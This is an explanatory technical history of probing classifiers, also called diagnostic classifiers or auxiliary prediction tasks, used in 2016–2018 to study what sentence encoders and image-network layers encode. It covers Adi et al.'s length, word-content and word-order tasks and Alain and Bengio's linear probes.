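# Diagnostic classifiers and auxiliary prediction tasks for sentence encoders, 2016 to 2018

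## Sentence encoders and why they were hard to inspect

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal vectors to predict a property of the network's input, such as the length of a sentence or the tense of its verb. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups, most of them in natural language processing, made probes a standard way of studying networks, under the names "auxiliary prediction tasks", "diagnostic classifiers" and "probing tasks". Much of the early work concerned sentence encoders, which are networks or formulas that turn a sentence of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers called a sentence embedding. Nobody chooses these numbers by hand, and a single number rarely has an obvious meaning, so an encoder could work well even when its makers had little idea what information the numbers contained.

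### From word vectors to sentence vectors

A neural network computes with numbers, so words must first be converted into numbers. A word vector is an ordered list of numbers, often a few hundred, that stands for one word. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described word2vec, the best-known way of getting these vectors. One version trained a simple model to guess a word from the four words before it and the four after it. A second version guessed the surrounding words from the one in the middle. The vectors start out random. After each guess, the training program adjusts them slightly to make the right answer more likely, and it repeats this over a very large body of text.

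Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, and some relations between words correspond to roughly constant differences between their vectors. Subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a result whose nearest word vector is "Queen". Mikolov and colleagues found that the same arithmetic often worked on grammatical pairs such as "walking" and "walked", or "mouse" and "mice". A word's vector can therefore carry information about tense and number before a sentence encoder processes it.

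The simplest sentence encoder averages the vectors of the words in a sentence, which gives a vector of the same size for every sentence. It ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get identical vectors. Papers of the period often call these averaged word vectors CBOW, for "continuous bag of words", which is confusing because Mikolov and colleagues had already used that name for the first of their two training methods.

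A recurrent network does take account of order. It processes the sentence one word at a time and maintains a vector, the hidden state, which it recomputes at each word. In the simplest version,

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ is the vector of the word at position t, hₜ is the state after that word, and hₜ₋₁ is the state before it. W and U are tables of weights and b is a list of constants, all of which the training adjusts; tanh is a function that squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Because W, U and b stay the same at every step, the network can handle a sentence of any length. The state after the last word can then serve as the sentence embedding.

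This simple version trains badly on long sequences. Training traces each error back through the steps to adjust the weights, and over many steps the error signal tends to shrink toward zero or grow uncontrollably. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), from 1997, eases the problem with a separate vector of memory cells and a set of gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each word. The gates control how much new content enters each memory cell, how much old content stays, and how much of the cell's content appears in the hidden state.

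Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) proposed a lighter design, now known as the gated recurrent unit (GRU), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*. The GRU has two gates and no separate memory. The reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into a candidate for the new state, and the update gate sets the mix of old state and candidate. With an update gate at 0.9, a unit keeps nine tenths of its old value and takes one tenth from the candidate, so it can preserve information across many words.

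Cho and colleagues put these units into an encoder-decoder, a pair of recurrent networks trained together. The encoder turns the input into one vector, and the decoder produces an output from that vector, word by word. Cho and colleagues used theirs to score pairs of English and French phrases inside an older translation system. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) translated whole sentences this way. One LSTM compressed the English sentence into 8,000 numbers, and another generated the French from them. Five such networks together scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 33.3 for a conventional phrase-based system. Anything about the English sentence that was to affect the French had to pass through those 8,000 numbers, so they evidently held a good deal of information about the sentence, but it was unclear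 what that information was.

An autoencoder can be trained on plain text, without the paired sentences that translation requires, because its decoder only has to reproduce the input sentence. *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (Dai and Le, 2015) trained LSTMs on this task and used the resulting weights to initialize text classifiers. *Skip-Thought Vectors* (Kiros, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) used a harder task, in which the decoder has to produce the sentences before and after the input. Given "I could see the cat on the steps", for example, it should produce "I got back home" as the previous sentence and "This was strange" as the next. Kiros and colleagues trained GRU networks for about two weeks on 74 million sentences from some 11,000 novels, and each network represented a sentence as 2,400 numbers. After training, researchers can discard the decoder and keep the encoder for general use.

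### What downstream scores could not settle

By 2015 there were many such encoders, and researchers compared them by their usefulness on downstream tasks, which are practical uses of an embedding, such as telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Kiros and colleagues froze their encoder, computed vectors for the sentences in eight existing tasks, and trained a simple linear model on the vectors for each task.

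The most systematic comparison came from Hill, Cho and Korhonen (2016), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Sentences from Unlabelled Data*. They ran a wide range of encoders through six classification tasks, and also checked whether distances between vectors matched human ratings of how closely two sentences are related. For three encoders and three of the tasks, Hill and colleagues reported these accuracies, in per cent:

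| Encoder | Film reviews | Question types | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed word vectors | 73.6 | 82.2 | 67.6 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 62.6 | 80.2 | 74.3 |
| Skip-thought | 76.5 | 92.2 | 73.0 |

The autoencoder scored eleven points lower than a plain sum of word vectors at judging film reviews, but almost seven points higher at spotting paraphrases. Simple models did best on the human similarity ratings. Hill and colleagues concluded that the best encoder depends on the intended application, which is useful for choosing an encoder but does not explain the pattern. The autoencoder's vectors may have lost the words that express an opinion, or kept them in a form that a linear model could not pick up. Word order may also hardly matter for film reviews. The results fit all of these explanations because each task draws on many properties of a sentence at once.

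High scores can also come from shortcuts. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, cite Lai and Hockenmaier's finding that checking for negation words gave good accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows logically from another. An embedding could do well on that test while containing little about logic beyond the presence of "not". Conneau and colleagues also found, across more than forty embeddings, that those that better preserved which words were in the sentence tended to score higher on every downstream task they tried. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, had earlier objected that comparing embeddings by their downstream scores was too coarse to reveal what kind of information an embedding holds.

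### Looking at single units

Another approach was to examine the network's internal values directly. Sutskever and colleagues plotted the vectors of a few phrases in two dimensions and found that they clustered by meaning, which in these examples depended mainly on word order. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, examined individual memory cells. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code, then coloured the text by the value of one cell at a time. One cell acted as a line-length counter, starting high and falling with each character until the next line break. Another was on inside quotation marks and off outside them. It did this even for a quotation of about 230 characters, although the training procedure could trace errors back over only 100 characters.

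Tools for producing more such pictures soon appeared. In one of them, *LSTMVis* (2016) by Strobelt and colleagues, a user selects a stretch of text and looks for units that are active throughout it. Several units of an LSTM seemed to track the depth of nesting in an artificial language of nested brackets.

Still, visual inspection finds only properties that are visible in a single unit. A network may spread a property over hundreds of units, none of which shows a recognizable pattern on its own. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, made this argument against visual inspection and added that nobody can check cells by hand over a large number of examples. Finding a quotation-mark cell in an LSTM also doesn't help researchers compare that LSTM with an average of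 word vectors, which has no such cells.

### The probing recipe

Like downstream evaluation, probing trains a classifier on the vectors a sentence encoder produces. The classifier predicts one simple property of the sentence, rather than the opinion it expresses or whether it paraphrases another sentence.

1. Freeze the encoder. Its weights stay fixed from here on.
2. Collect vectors. Run many sentences through the encoder and store the vector of each.
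3. Label every sentence with the property, for instance "past" or "present". An automatic grammar parser can often supply the labels.
4. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label. It gets the vector and never the sentence.
5. Test the probe on held-out sentences, which played no part in its training. On the training sentences it could score well by memorising them.
6. Compare the accuracy with a baseline, meaning what one could reach without the encoder's vectors. The plainest is the majority baseline: always guess the commonest label.

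To illustrate the fourth step with invented numbers, suppose an encoder gives only three numbers per sentence and the training set has four sentences.

| Sentence | Vector (invented) | Tense | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| She walks home | 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 | present | −0.3 |
| The boys laugh | 0.6, 0.8, 0.1 | present | −0.2 |
| He closed the door | 0.5, 0.2, 0.6 | past | +0.3 |
| The rain stopped | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | past | +0.3 |

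Someone who inspects the vectors one number at a time will find no "tense unit", because no cut-off on the first, second or third number separates past from present. The difference between the first two numbers does separate them. A probe that can weight and add the numbers can find this rule by using weights of 1, −1 and 0 and answering "past" whenever the sum is above zero. On the held-out sentences, the probe correctly answers "past" for "The dogs barked", whose vector 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 gives +0.4. It also answers "past" for "He sings badly", whose vector 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 gives +0.1, although that sentence is in the present tense.

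In another invented example, the probe is right on 880 of 1,000 held-out sentences, an accuracy of 88%. If half of those sentences are in the past tense, the majority baseline is 50% and the probe has done well. If 850 of them are, always answering "past" scores 85%, and the probe improves on that by only three percentage points.

The real tense task of Conneau and colleagues has the same form on a larger scale. It has 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for tuning the probe's settings and 10,000 for testing. Half the sentences are past and half are present, so the majority baseline is 50%. No main verb form in the test set occurs as a main verb in the training set, so a probe cannot succeed by remembering that "walked" went with "past".

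The notation in this report simplifies that of Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method. An encoder *f* turns a sentence *x* into a vector *f*(*x*). A probe *g* takes that vector and outputs *g*(*f*(*x*)), its prediction of a property *z*. Accuracy is the share of held-out sentences for which the prediction equals *z*. Training the probe changes *g* but not *f*. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in *f*(*x*), plus a constant, for each possible answer, although a single sum is enough when there are only two answers. A multilayer probe has at least one hidden layer between *f*(*x*) and the output, which lets it learn rules that no weighted sum can express.

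### Three inferences from a probe's score

Accuracy measures how well the classifier *g* performs on a particular set of vectors. The early studies wanted to use it to draw conclusions about the encoder *f*, but that inference may not hold.

An accuracy of 88% directly shows only that this probe, given this much labelled data, found a rule that carries over to new sentences. Hupkes and colleagues went further and took high accuracy to indicate that the network computes the information in question. Conneau and colleagues similarly took success on their tense task to mean that the encoder stores readable tense information. But part of the accuracy may come from the probe, which also learns, or from the word vectors that went into the encoder.

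Hupkes and colleagues wrote that low accuracy suggests the property is absent, while Adi and colleagues allowed that it might be present but not in a useful form. For example, an encoder might mark the past tense by giving two numbers in its vector the same sign, and the present by giving them opposite signs. Tense is then fully recoverable from the vector, but no linear probe can separate the two classes, because no weighted sum of two numbers indicates whether their signs agree. A multilayer probe can learn the rule.

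A probe can show that a property is encoded, but not that the network uses it. In the toy example, the difference between the first two numbers indicates the tense. A decoder that translates from the same vectors might ignore that difference and get its French verb endings from something else, and the probe would still score 88%. Belinkov explains that the probe is trained separately from the original network, so its score does not depend on what the network later does with its vectors. To find out whether the decoder uses tense, one has to remove or alter tense in the vector and see whether the translation changes. According to Belinkov, early probing work largely assumed that networks use the properties they encode.

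## Predicting length, word content and word order from sentence vectors, 2015 to 2016

Researchers trained classifiers on the vectors of single words before those of whole sentences. Two studies on single words appeared at a conference in Lisbon in September 2015. Both compared the classifier's score with a baseline and an estimated ceiling.

### Forerunners: reading single words

Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers on word vectors from seven languages, including Basque, Hungarian and Polish. A classifier had to predict, from a single word's vector alone, the word's part of speech or, where the data recorded them, its gender, case, number or tense. Two further tasks were to predict the word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, and the part of speech of that other word. These word vectors stay the same wherever the word occurs, so a classifier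 has to give the same answer for "put" whether it is past or present. Köhn therefore estimated the highest accuracy a classifier could reach by giving each word the label it most often had in the training data.

The better vectors came close to this ceiling on every task. Köhn got 94.4% accuracy on part of speech with vectors from skip-gram, the word2vec training method that predicts surrounding words from the middle word. Earlier researchers had sorted such vectors into 1,000 clusters, assigned each cluster a part of speech, and got between 81 and 86% right. Köhn suspected that the clustering had lost information.

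Köhn also worked out that if a linear classifier labels words with high accuracy, most vectors of a given class, such as nouns, lie together in one convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The classifier computes one weighted sum per class and picks the class with the largest. Along the line between two vectors labeled "noun", the difference between the "noun" sum and any other sum changes at a constant rate. That difference is positive at both ends, so it is positive all the way along, and every vector on the line is also labeled "noun".

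Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, tested word vectors for facts about the world rather than grammar. They took word2vec vectors for the names of 260 countries and 1,645 cities and trained a logistic regression, a linear model whose output lies between 0 and 1, to predict entries in the public database Freebase. For countries there were 707 numerical facts, such as the fertility rate in a given year, and 247 yes-or-no facts, such as membership of the World Bank. They tested the model on countries it had not been trained on. It was right on 90% of yes-or-no facts, compared with 86% for always guessing the more common answer. As a ceiling, they trained the same kind of model on the database entries themselves, and it reached 96%. They scored numerical facts by rank, and the predictions were off by an average of 22% of the length of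 the ranked list of countries, compared with 35% for guessing the mean and 14% for the ceiling.

The model predicted latitude and longitude best among the numerical facts. It did worse than the baseline on ISO's numeric country codes, which are assigned in roughly alphabetical order, as expected of arbitrary labels that don't affect how people write about a country. International calling codes look just as arbitrary, yet the model predicted them well. Gupta and colleagues traced this to geography, since codes beginning with 2 belong to Africa and those beginning with 4 to western and northern Europe. The model could therefore predict calling codes from information about location, even if the vectors held nothing about telephones. A probe can succeed at one property by using another that correlates with it, and the same problem came up with sentences a year later.

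### Sentences that share their words

In August 2016, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik extended the method to sentence vectors in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*. They were interested in composition, or how the meanings of words combine into the meaning of a sentence. They argued that one should be able to tell from a vector for "The dog didn't bark, but chased the cat" that a chase took place, that the dog did the chasing, and that there was no barking. They compared the approach to neuroscience studies that decode what a person is reading from brain activity.

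A test of whether a sentence vector records that a professor did the recommending must not let the classifier succeed just by detecting the words "professor" and "recommend". Ettinger and colleagues therefore proposed negative examples with the same words in other roles. "The professor recommended the student" gets a positive label and "the student recommended the professor" a negative one. They also proposed sentences in which adjacent words suggest the wrong agent. In "the professor that liked the school recommended the researcher", the words "the school recommended" appear together, although the professor did the recommending.

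Their experiment tested this idea on a small scale, with 1,000 training sentences and 500 test sentences per task. It covered the skip-thought encoder of Kiros and colleagues, which learned by predicting neighbouring sentences, and averages of two kinds of word vectors, GloVe and Paragram. GloVe derives word vectors from counts of which words occur together, while Paragram vectors were trained so that their averages would represent phrase meanings well. The probe was again a logistic regression. The scores are percentages.

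| Task | Averaged GloVe | Averaged Paragram | Skip-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain "school"? | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Does it mention a human? | 99.9 | 90.5 | 99.0 |
| Is the school doing the action? | 48.0 | 48.6 | 91.2 |

In the second task, none of the words for humans in the test sentences had occurred in training, so the probe had to detect something such words have in common. In the third task, every sentence contained "school", either performing the action or receiving it, in the active or passive voice. Averaged word vectors could not solve this task, because swapping the two nouns in a sentence reverses the answer but leaves the average unchanged.

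The skip-thought score of 91% needs careful interpretation, because Ettinger and colleagues warned that a fairly simple word-order rule could solve a task with such simple sentences. The position of "school" is not enough by itself, since the agent comes first in an active sentence and last in a passive one. Suppose the vector encoded only whether "school" came first and whether the sentence was passive, using one number for each. A linear probe could then get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75% if they were equally common. For a probe to reach 91%, the vector must encode something closer to the answer, but perhaps only whether "school" follows "by", which is much less than a general record of who did what to whom.

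### Three tasks for any sentence encoder

Adi and colleagues released their paper in the same month. They tested linguistically simpler properties than Ettinger and colleagues did, choosing three that any sequence has: its length, the items in it, and their order. This let them build very large data sets automatically and compare encoders of different kinds and sizes. They introduced the term "auxiliary prediction tasks" in this paper, which they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017.

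They trained two kinds of encoder on a million Wikipedia sentences of 5 to 70 words. One averaged word2vec vectors, and the other was an LSTM autoencoder. They trained each kind with vectors of 100, 300, 500, 750 and 1,000 dimensions so that they could compare the two at the same size.

For the probes, Adi and colleagues took 200,000 of these sentences, 150,000 for training and 25,000 each for tuning and testing. The encoders had already trained on all of them, including the test sentences held out from the probes. This was deliberate, so that the probes would examine what were presumably the encoders' best vectors. The scores therefore indicate what an encoder preserves under favourable conditions.

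| Task | What the probe gets | What it predicts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | the sentence vector | which of eight length ranges the sentence falls in | 20.1% |
| Word content | the sentence vector and one word vector | whether the word is in the sentence | 50% |
| Word order | the sentence vector and two word vectors | whether the first word comes before the second | 50% |

The length ranges run from 5–8 words to 34–70, and the shortest range is the commonest, which gives the baseline of 20.1%.

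In the word content task, a positive example pairs a sentence with a random word from it. Adi and colleagues first made negative examples by pairing the sentence with a random word from the whole collection, but the probe tended to memorise which words were usually positive and which usually negative, without relating the word to the sentence. They therefore required every negative word to serve as a positive example for some other sentence. This prevents the crudest form of memorising but does not necessarily balance the labels for each word. "The" occurs in so many sentences that it can seldom be a negative example, so a probe that used only the word could still do somewhat better than chance.

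Positive and negative examples are more closely balanced in the word-order task. Two random words from each sentence form a positive example in their true order and a negative example when swapped.

All the probes were multilayer probes with one hidden layer. Adi and colleagues tried up to three layers and several settings before choosing this design. For two of the tasks some non-linearity is indispensable. Write **s** for the sentence vector and **w** for the word vector. A linear probe on the pair computes

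score = **a**·**s** + **b**·**w** + c

where **a** and **b** are lists of weights, the dot stands for multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products, and c is a constant. Changing the word changes the score by the same amount whatever the sentence is, so the probe would rank "dog" above "treaty" for every sentence or for none. It could never check whether the word and the sentence match. The same holds for word order, where the sentence's contribution would be identical for a pair and for the swapped pair.

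The drawback is the probe's size. Its hidden layer was as wide as its input, so with vectors of 1,000 numbers the word-order probe had 3,000 inputs, 3,000 hidden units and nine million weights between them. Adi and colleagues trained it on 300,000 examples, two from each sentence. To discourage memorising, they used dropout at a rate of 0.8, which turned off a random 80% of the hidden units at each training step.

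### The scores, and what changed with vector size

Given enough dimensions, probes trained on the LSTM vectors assigned between 82 and 87% of the sentences to the right length range. Probes trained on averaged vectors reached 45 to 65%, depending on vector size. This surprised Adi and colleagues, because dividing a sum by the number of words might seem to remove information about length.

The ranking reversed on word content. Averaged word vectors with 100 or 300 dimensions beat every LSTM by a wide margin, but larger ones did much worse. The LSTM's accuracy rose with size up to 750 dimensions, then dropped at 1,000. For both kinds of vector, accuracy fell roughly linearly as sentences grew longer.

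The drop at 1,000 dimensions is unlikely to be chance variation among the test sentences, since a significance test gave a very small p-value. But we can't tell from this test whether another LSTM of the same size, trained from a different random start, would show a drop too.

The advantage of averaged word vectors on word content may help explain why the LSTM autoencoder of Hill and colleagues did so badly on film reviews. It makes it more plausible that the autoencoder had lost the words that express an opinion, although Adi and colleagues trained different encoders on different text, and their word-content task covers all sorts of words. Adi and colleagues suggested that vectors strong on word content should suit text classification and that vectors strong on length and order should suit grammatical parsing, but they tested neither suggestion.

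On word order, a probe using the LSTM's 1,000-dimensional sentence vectors got 91% of word pairs right. A probe using averaged word vectors got 70% right, 20 points above the baseline, even though averaging ignores word order.

### How a probe finds word order in an average

Adi and colleagues suspected that the probe was exploiting typical English word order. A probe given the vectors of "the" and "ocean" can guess which comes first without any information about the sentence. To check, they retrained the probe on the word pairs without the sentence vector. For averaged vectors, accuracy fell by only about three points, so the word pairs accounted for about 17 of the 20 points above chance. The LSTM's accuracy dropped significantly without the sentence vector, so the LSTM's sentence vectors do carry information about order. But the fair baseline for the LSTM's 91% is the probe's accuracy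 on its word vectors alone, not the 50% expected by chance.

The remaining three points for averages can also be explained without assuming that averages encode word order. An average contains information about the other words in the sentence, which can affect the likely order of a pair. For example, "he" usually comes before "did" in a statement, but if the sentence also contains "why", the order is more likely to be "why did he". Adi and colleagues attributed the gain to correlations of this sort.

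As a second control, Adi and colleagues removed the regularities of English word order by randomly shuffling the words of every sentence, then repeated all three experiments with the same encoders. With averaged vectors, accuracy on word order fell to chance, because averaging discards word order, and the other two scores stayed the same. The LSTM had never been trained on shuffled text, but it scored about as well as before on all three tasks, with a small but consistent drop on word order. They concluded that the LSTM encoder can encode sequences in general and hardly depends on English word order.

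The autoencoder's decoder did depend on natural word order. The largest LSTM's decoder reproduced shuffled sentences much less well, and its BLEU score against the original sentence fell from 32.5 to 8.2. Adi and colleagues inferred that most of the language-specific information is in the decoder.

They ran the same test on the skip-thought encoder, using its makers' recommended vectors of 4,800 numbers, and found a different pattern:

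| Skip-thought vectors | Length | Word content | Word order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 82.1% | 79.7% | 81.1% |
| Shuffled sentences | 68.2% | 76.4% | 76.5% |

Shuffling the words of a sentence does not change its length, yet accuracy on length fell by 14 points, so the way the skip-thought encoder records length must depend on having ordinary English as input. Its training task may be the reason, since an encoder that predicts the next sentence gains more from specialising in normal prose than one that only repeats its input. But the skip-thought encoder was also trained on novels and used a different type of recurrent unit and a much larger network, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training task. Adi and colleagues called the direct comparison "unfair" for reasons like these.

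The controls fit poorly with the paper's summary, which lists among its findings that averaged vectors "encode a non-trivial amount of information" about word order. Ettinger and colleagues had found that such averages performed at chance when the data included both orderings of the same words. The two results are consistent because a vector can help someone work out the word order without containing it. An average contains the words, and in English the words often leave little choice about the order. Malkin, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, later found that one can rarely rearrange the words of an English sentence or phrase into another with substantially different information. So a reader who knows English could often rebuild a sentence from its unordered words. In the probing experiment, the knowledge of English came from the word vectors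 and the probe's training.

### Why an average reveals the length of a sentence

Averaged word vectors predict sentence length for a different reason. To test whether certain words indicate that a sentence is long or short, Adi and colleagues first replaced every word with a random one from the dictionary, kept the number of words the same, and repeated the length task. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the choice of words could not be the main source of the length information, though it may well be a minor one. *Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It* (2022) points to a statistical dependence between the length of a sentence and the probabilities of its words, which random replacement destroys.

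When you average numbers scattered around zero, positive and negative values cancel, and the more numbers there are, the closer the average usually comes to zero. Averaging word vectors does this separately in each dimension, so long sentences should have vectors with smaller norms than short ones.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate in an idealised case. Let each word vector have d numbers, all independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.)

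1. In each position, the average over n words has mean 0 and variance 1/n, because the variance of an average of independent values shrinks in proportion to their number.
2. With a mean of 0, the variance is also the expected square of the value, so each position contributes 1/n to the expected sum of squares.
3. Over d positions the expected sum of squares is d/n.
4. The norm, meaning the geometric length of the vector, is the square root of the sum of squares. It is therefore about √(d/n).

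For vectors of 300 numbers this gives:

| Words in the sentence | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the average | 7.7 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

A probe that can estimate the norm can thus estimate the number of words. The estimate is less accurate for long sentences, because going from 5 words to 6 reduces the norm by about 9%, but going from 30 to 31 reduces it by less than 2%. If the entries follow a bell curve, chance alone makes the norm vary by about 4% between sentences of the same length, which is enough to hide the effect of one extra word in a long sentence. A probe that only has to pick a range four or five words wide can still do far better than 20%.

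The probe's hidden layer matters here too. In the idealised case, the vectors of five-word sentences lie on a sphere of radius 7.7 around zero, and those of twenty-word sentences lie on a sphere of radius 3.9 inside it. Any convex region that contains the outer sphere also contains the inner one, so by Köhn's argument a linear classifier could not separate the two groups, even though their norms differ. A multilayer probe can separate them because it can approximate the norm by combining several weighted sums.

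The same arithmetic helps to explain why averages do so well on word content. If a word is in the sentence, the average contains its vector divided by n, so the dot product of the word's vector and the average has an expected value of d/n. If the word is absent, the expected value is 0. The other words add random scatter of about √(d/n) in both cases, so the gap between the two expected values is about √(d/n) times the scatter. With 300-dimensional vectors, that ratio is nearly four for a 20-word sentence but only about two for a 70-word sentence, which agrees with the observed decline on longer sentences. It does not agree with the decline for large vectors, since the ratio should rise with d. The cause may be the training of the larger word vectors, or the probe, whose number of weights grows with the square of the vector size while its training set stays the same.

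### Separating the norm from the direction

The calculation shows that the norm could carry sentence length, but not how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the norm in real vectors, whose entries are neither independent nor exactly centred on zero. In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) found a way to test this by scrambling either the norm or the direction of each vector while keeping the other unchanged. They scrambled the norm by scaling each vector to a random norm, and the direction by replacing each vector with random numbers scaled to the original norm. They then trained new probes on the altered vectors, 50 times for each condition, and averaged the scores.

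They averaged 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and used a later version of the length task, with six length ranges, from a collection of ten probing tasks published in 2018. They also averaged word vectors from BERT, a 2018 language model that gives a word different vectors in different contexts. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the probe's score for a class is higher for a random member of that class than for a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

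| Sentence length (AUC) | Averaged GloVe | Averaged BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors unaltered | 0.948 | 0.973 |
| Norm scrambled | 0.938 | 0.973 |
| Direction scrambled | 0.548 | 0.505 |
| Both scrambled | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In GloVe averages, the norm carries information about length, since the probe scores reliably above chance when only the norm is intact. But removing the norm lowers the probe's score by just a hundredth of a point. Klubička and Kelleher also found that longer sentences had smaller norms, as the calculation predicts. The correlation was −0.38 for the ordinary norm and −0.73 for an alternative that adds up the absolute values of the entries.

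This makes the norm a weaker explanation of the high scores, at least for GloVe. But Adi and colleagues used word2vec vectors trained on their own data, and the split between norm and direction may be different there. The score of 0.548 may also understate how much information the norm contains, because a probe that gets 300 random numbers has to learn from examples how to work out their joint norm, which is difficult.

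The direction of an averaged sentence vector probably also carries information about length. If the word vectors scatter around a common nonzero mean vector, the average of many words approaches that mean, so long sentences point in more similar directions than short ones do. For example, if every entry has mean 0.5 and variance 1, the cosine between the average and the common mean (a measure of alignment, with 1 for identical directions) is about 0.75 for 5 words and 0.91 for 20. A probe could read length from this alignment even if someone had scrambled every norm.

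A common mean also makes the norm less informative. With mean 1 and variance 1 in every entry, the norm for d = 300 falls only from 19.0 at 5 words to 17.7 at 20, because the mean dominates it. Klubička and Kelleher reported that the explanation from zero-centred values fails for BERT, whose values are not centred on zero and whose norm carried almost no information about length. BERT's norm did carry some information about whether two neighbouring words in the sentence had been swapped, with a score of 0.556 when only the norm was intact.

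### What a failed prediction means

Adi and colleagues assumed that if they could not train a classifier to predict a property from a vector, then the vector did not encode that property, or did not encode it in a useful way given how people were likely to use the vector. The qualification about usefulness matters because most applications at the time trained a fairly simple classifier on sentence vectors. If a small network cannot extract a property from 150,000 sentences, that property is of little help to someone building a sentiment classifier with far fewer.

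When the LSTM's sentence vectors grew from 750 numbers to 1,000, the largest size, probes became worse at telling which words were in the sentence, while the decoder became better at reproducing it. Adi and colleagues proposed that the larger decoder was a better model of English and could predict more of the words without the vector, so the encoder needed to store fewer. If so, the probe measured a real loss. But the decoder was trained with the encoder for days, and the probe was trained afterwards, so the larger vectors may have held just as much about the words in a form that only the decoder had learned to use. The word-content score doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The difference hardly matters to a user who plans to discard the decoder. Under either explanation, Adi and colleagues were right to conclude that BLEU is a poor guide to choosing an encoder.

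Adi and colleagues acknowledged that their tasks were narrow. Length, content and order are surface properties, and none of the three tasks measures whether an encoder generalises over grammar or meaning, or corresponds to a practical application. The results might also hold only for the data they used, although they thought their Wikipedia sample was representative of English in these three respects. They left tasks for grammar and meaning to future work.

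## Linear probes on the layers of image networks, 2016

Adi and colleagues gave their probes only the encoder's output, one vector per sentence. A deep network also computes a vector at each layer before its output. Two months later, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (October 2016), Alain and Bengio trained a separate classifier on each layer of image-recognition networks. They called each classifier a "linear classifier probe", or "probe" for short.

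An image network takes the pixel values of a picture as input. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes every sum through a non-linear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a convolutional layer, the same small set of weights slides across the picture, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs. The last layer outputs a probability for each class, such as "lion" or "truck".

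### A linear classifier on every layer

If **h** is the vector of values at some layer, the probe on that layer computes

softmax(W**h** + **b**)

W contains one row of weights per class and **b** one constant per class, so W**h** + **b** is a list of scores. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by replacing each score sₖ with e^sₖ divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts W and **b** to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives the correct class.

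The network's last layer is also a linear classifier, and Alain and Bengio regarded all the earlier layers as preparation for it. A linear probe on an earlier layer therefore measures how far that preparation has progressed. A multilayer probe would measure this less clearly, because a large enough one could perform the remaining layers' computation itself and score well at every layer.

Linear probes are also easy to train, because their loss is convex. For an image whose correct class is k, the loss is

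−sₖ + log(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …)

The scores depend linearly on W and **b**, and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a convex function of the scores. The loss is therefore convex in W and **b**, and so is its average over many images. A straight line between any two points on a convex surface never dips below the surface, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum above the best value. Training runs that start from different random weights should reach the same loss, so a difference between two layers can't come from an unlucky start.

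This guarantee covers only the loss on the training images. A probe with many weights can still overfit, and Alain and Bengio sometimes stopped training early to prevent this. Several people suggested multilayer probes, but Alain and Bengio thought it premature to give up convexity. Adi and colleagues had no such guarantee because their probes had a hidden layer.

Training normally passes a gradient back through every layer, specifying how to change each weight to reduce the error. Alain and Bengio blocked the gradient between probe and network, so the probe's errors changed only W and **b**. They compared probes to thermometers that take the temperature in many places at once.

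In one experiment, they built a network of 128 layers, too deep for ordinary training to work, and attached a linear classifier at every sixteenth layer. These classifiers were not probes, because their gradients passed into the network and adjusted its weights. This made the network trainable.

### Less information, easier to read

Measuring how much information each layer contains about the class may seem more natural than training a linear probe. The standard measure in information theory is mutual information, I(X;Y), the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. If X is one of two equally likely classes and Y determines which, I(X;Y) is one bit.

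Let X be the class of a picture, Y its pixels and Z the values at some layer. The network computes Z from Y without any further access to X, which information theorists write as X → Y → Z. The data processing inequality then states that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof takes one line. There are two ways to add up what Y and Z together reveal about X, starting with either of them:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

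I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already knows Y. It is zero because the network computes Z from Y alone. I(X;Y|Z) can't be negative, so I(X;Y) is at least as large as I(X;Z).

The same argument applies from each layer to the next, so no layer can contain more information about the class than the raw pixels do. Alain and Bengio answered "technically, none" when they asked how much information each layer gains. Yet a linear classifier does far better on the late layers of a trained network than on the pixels.

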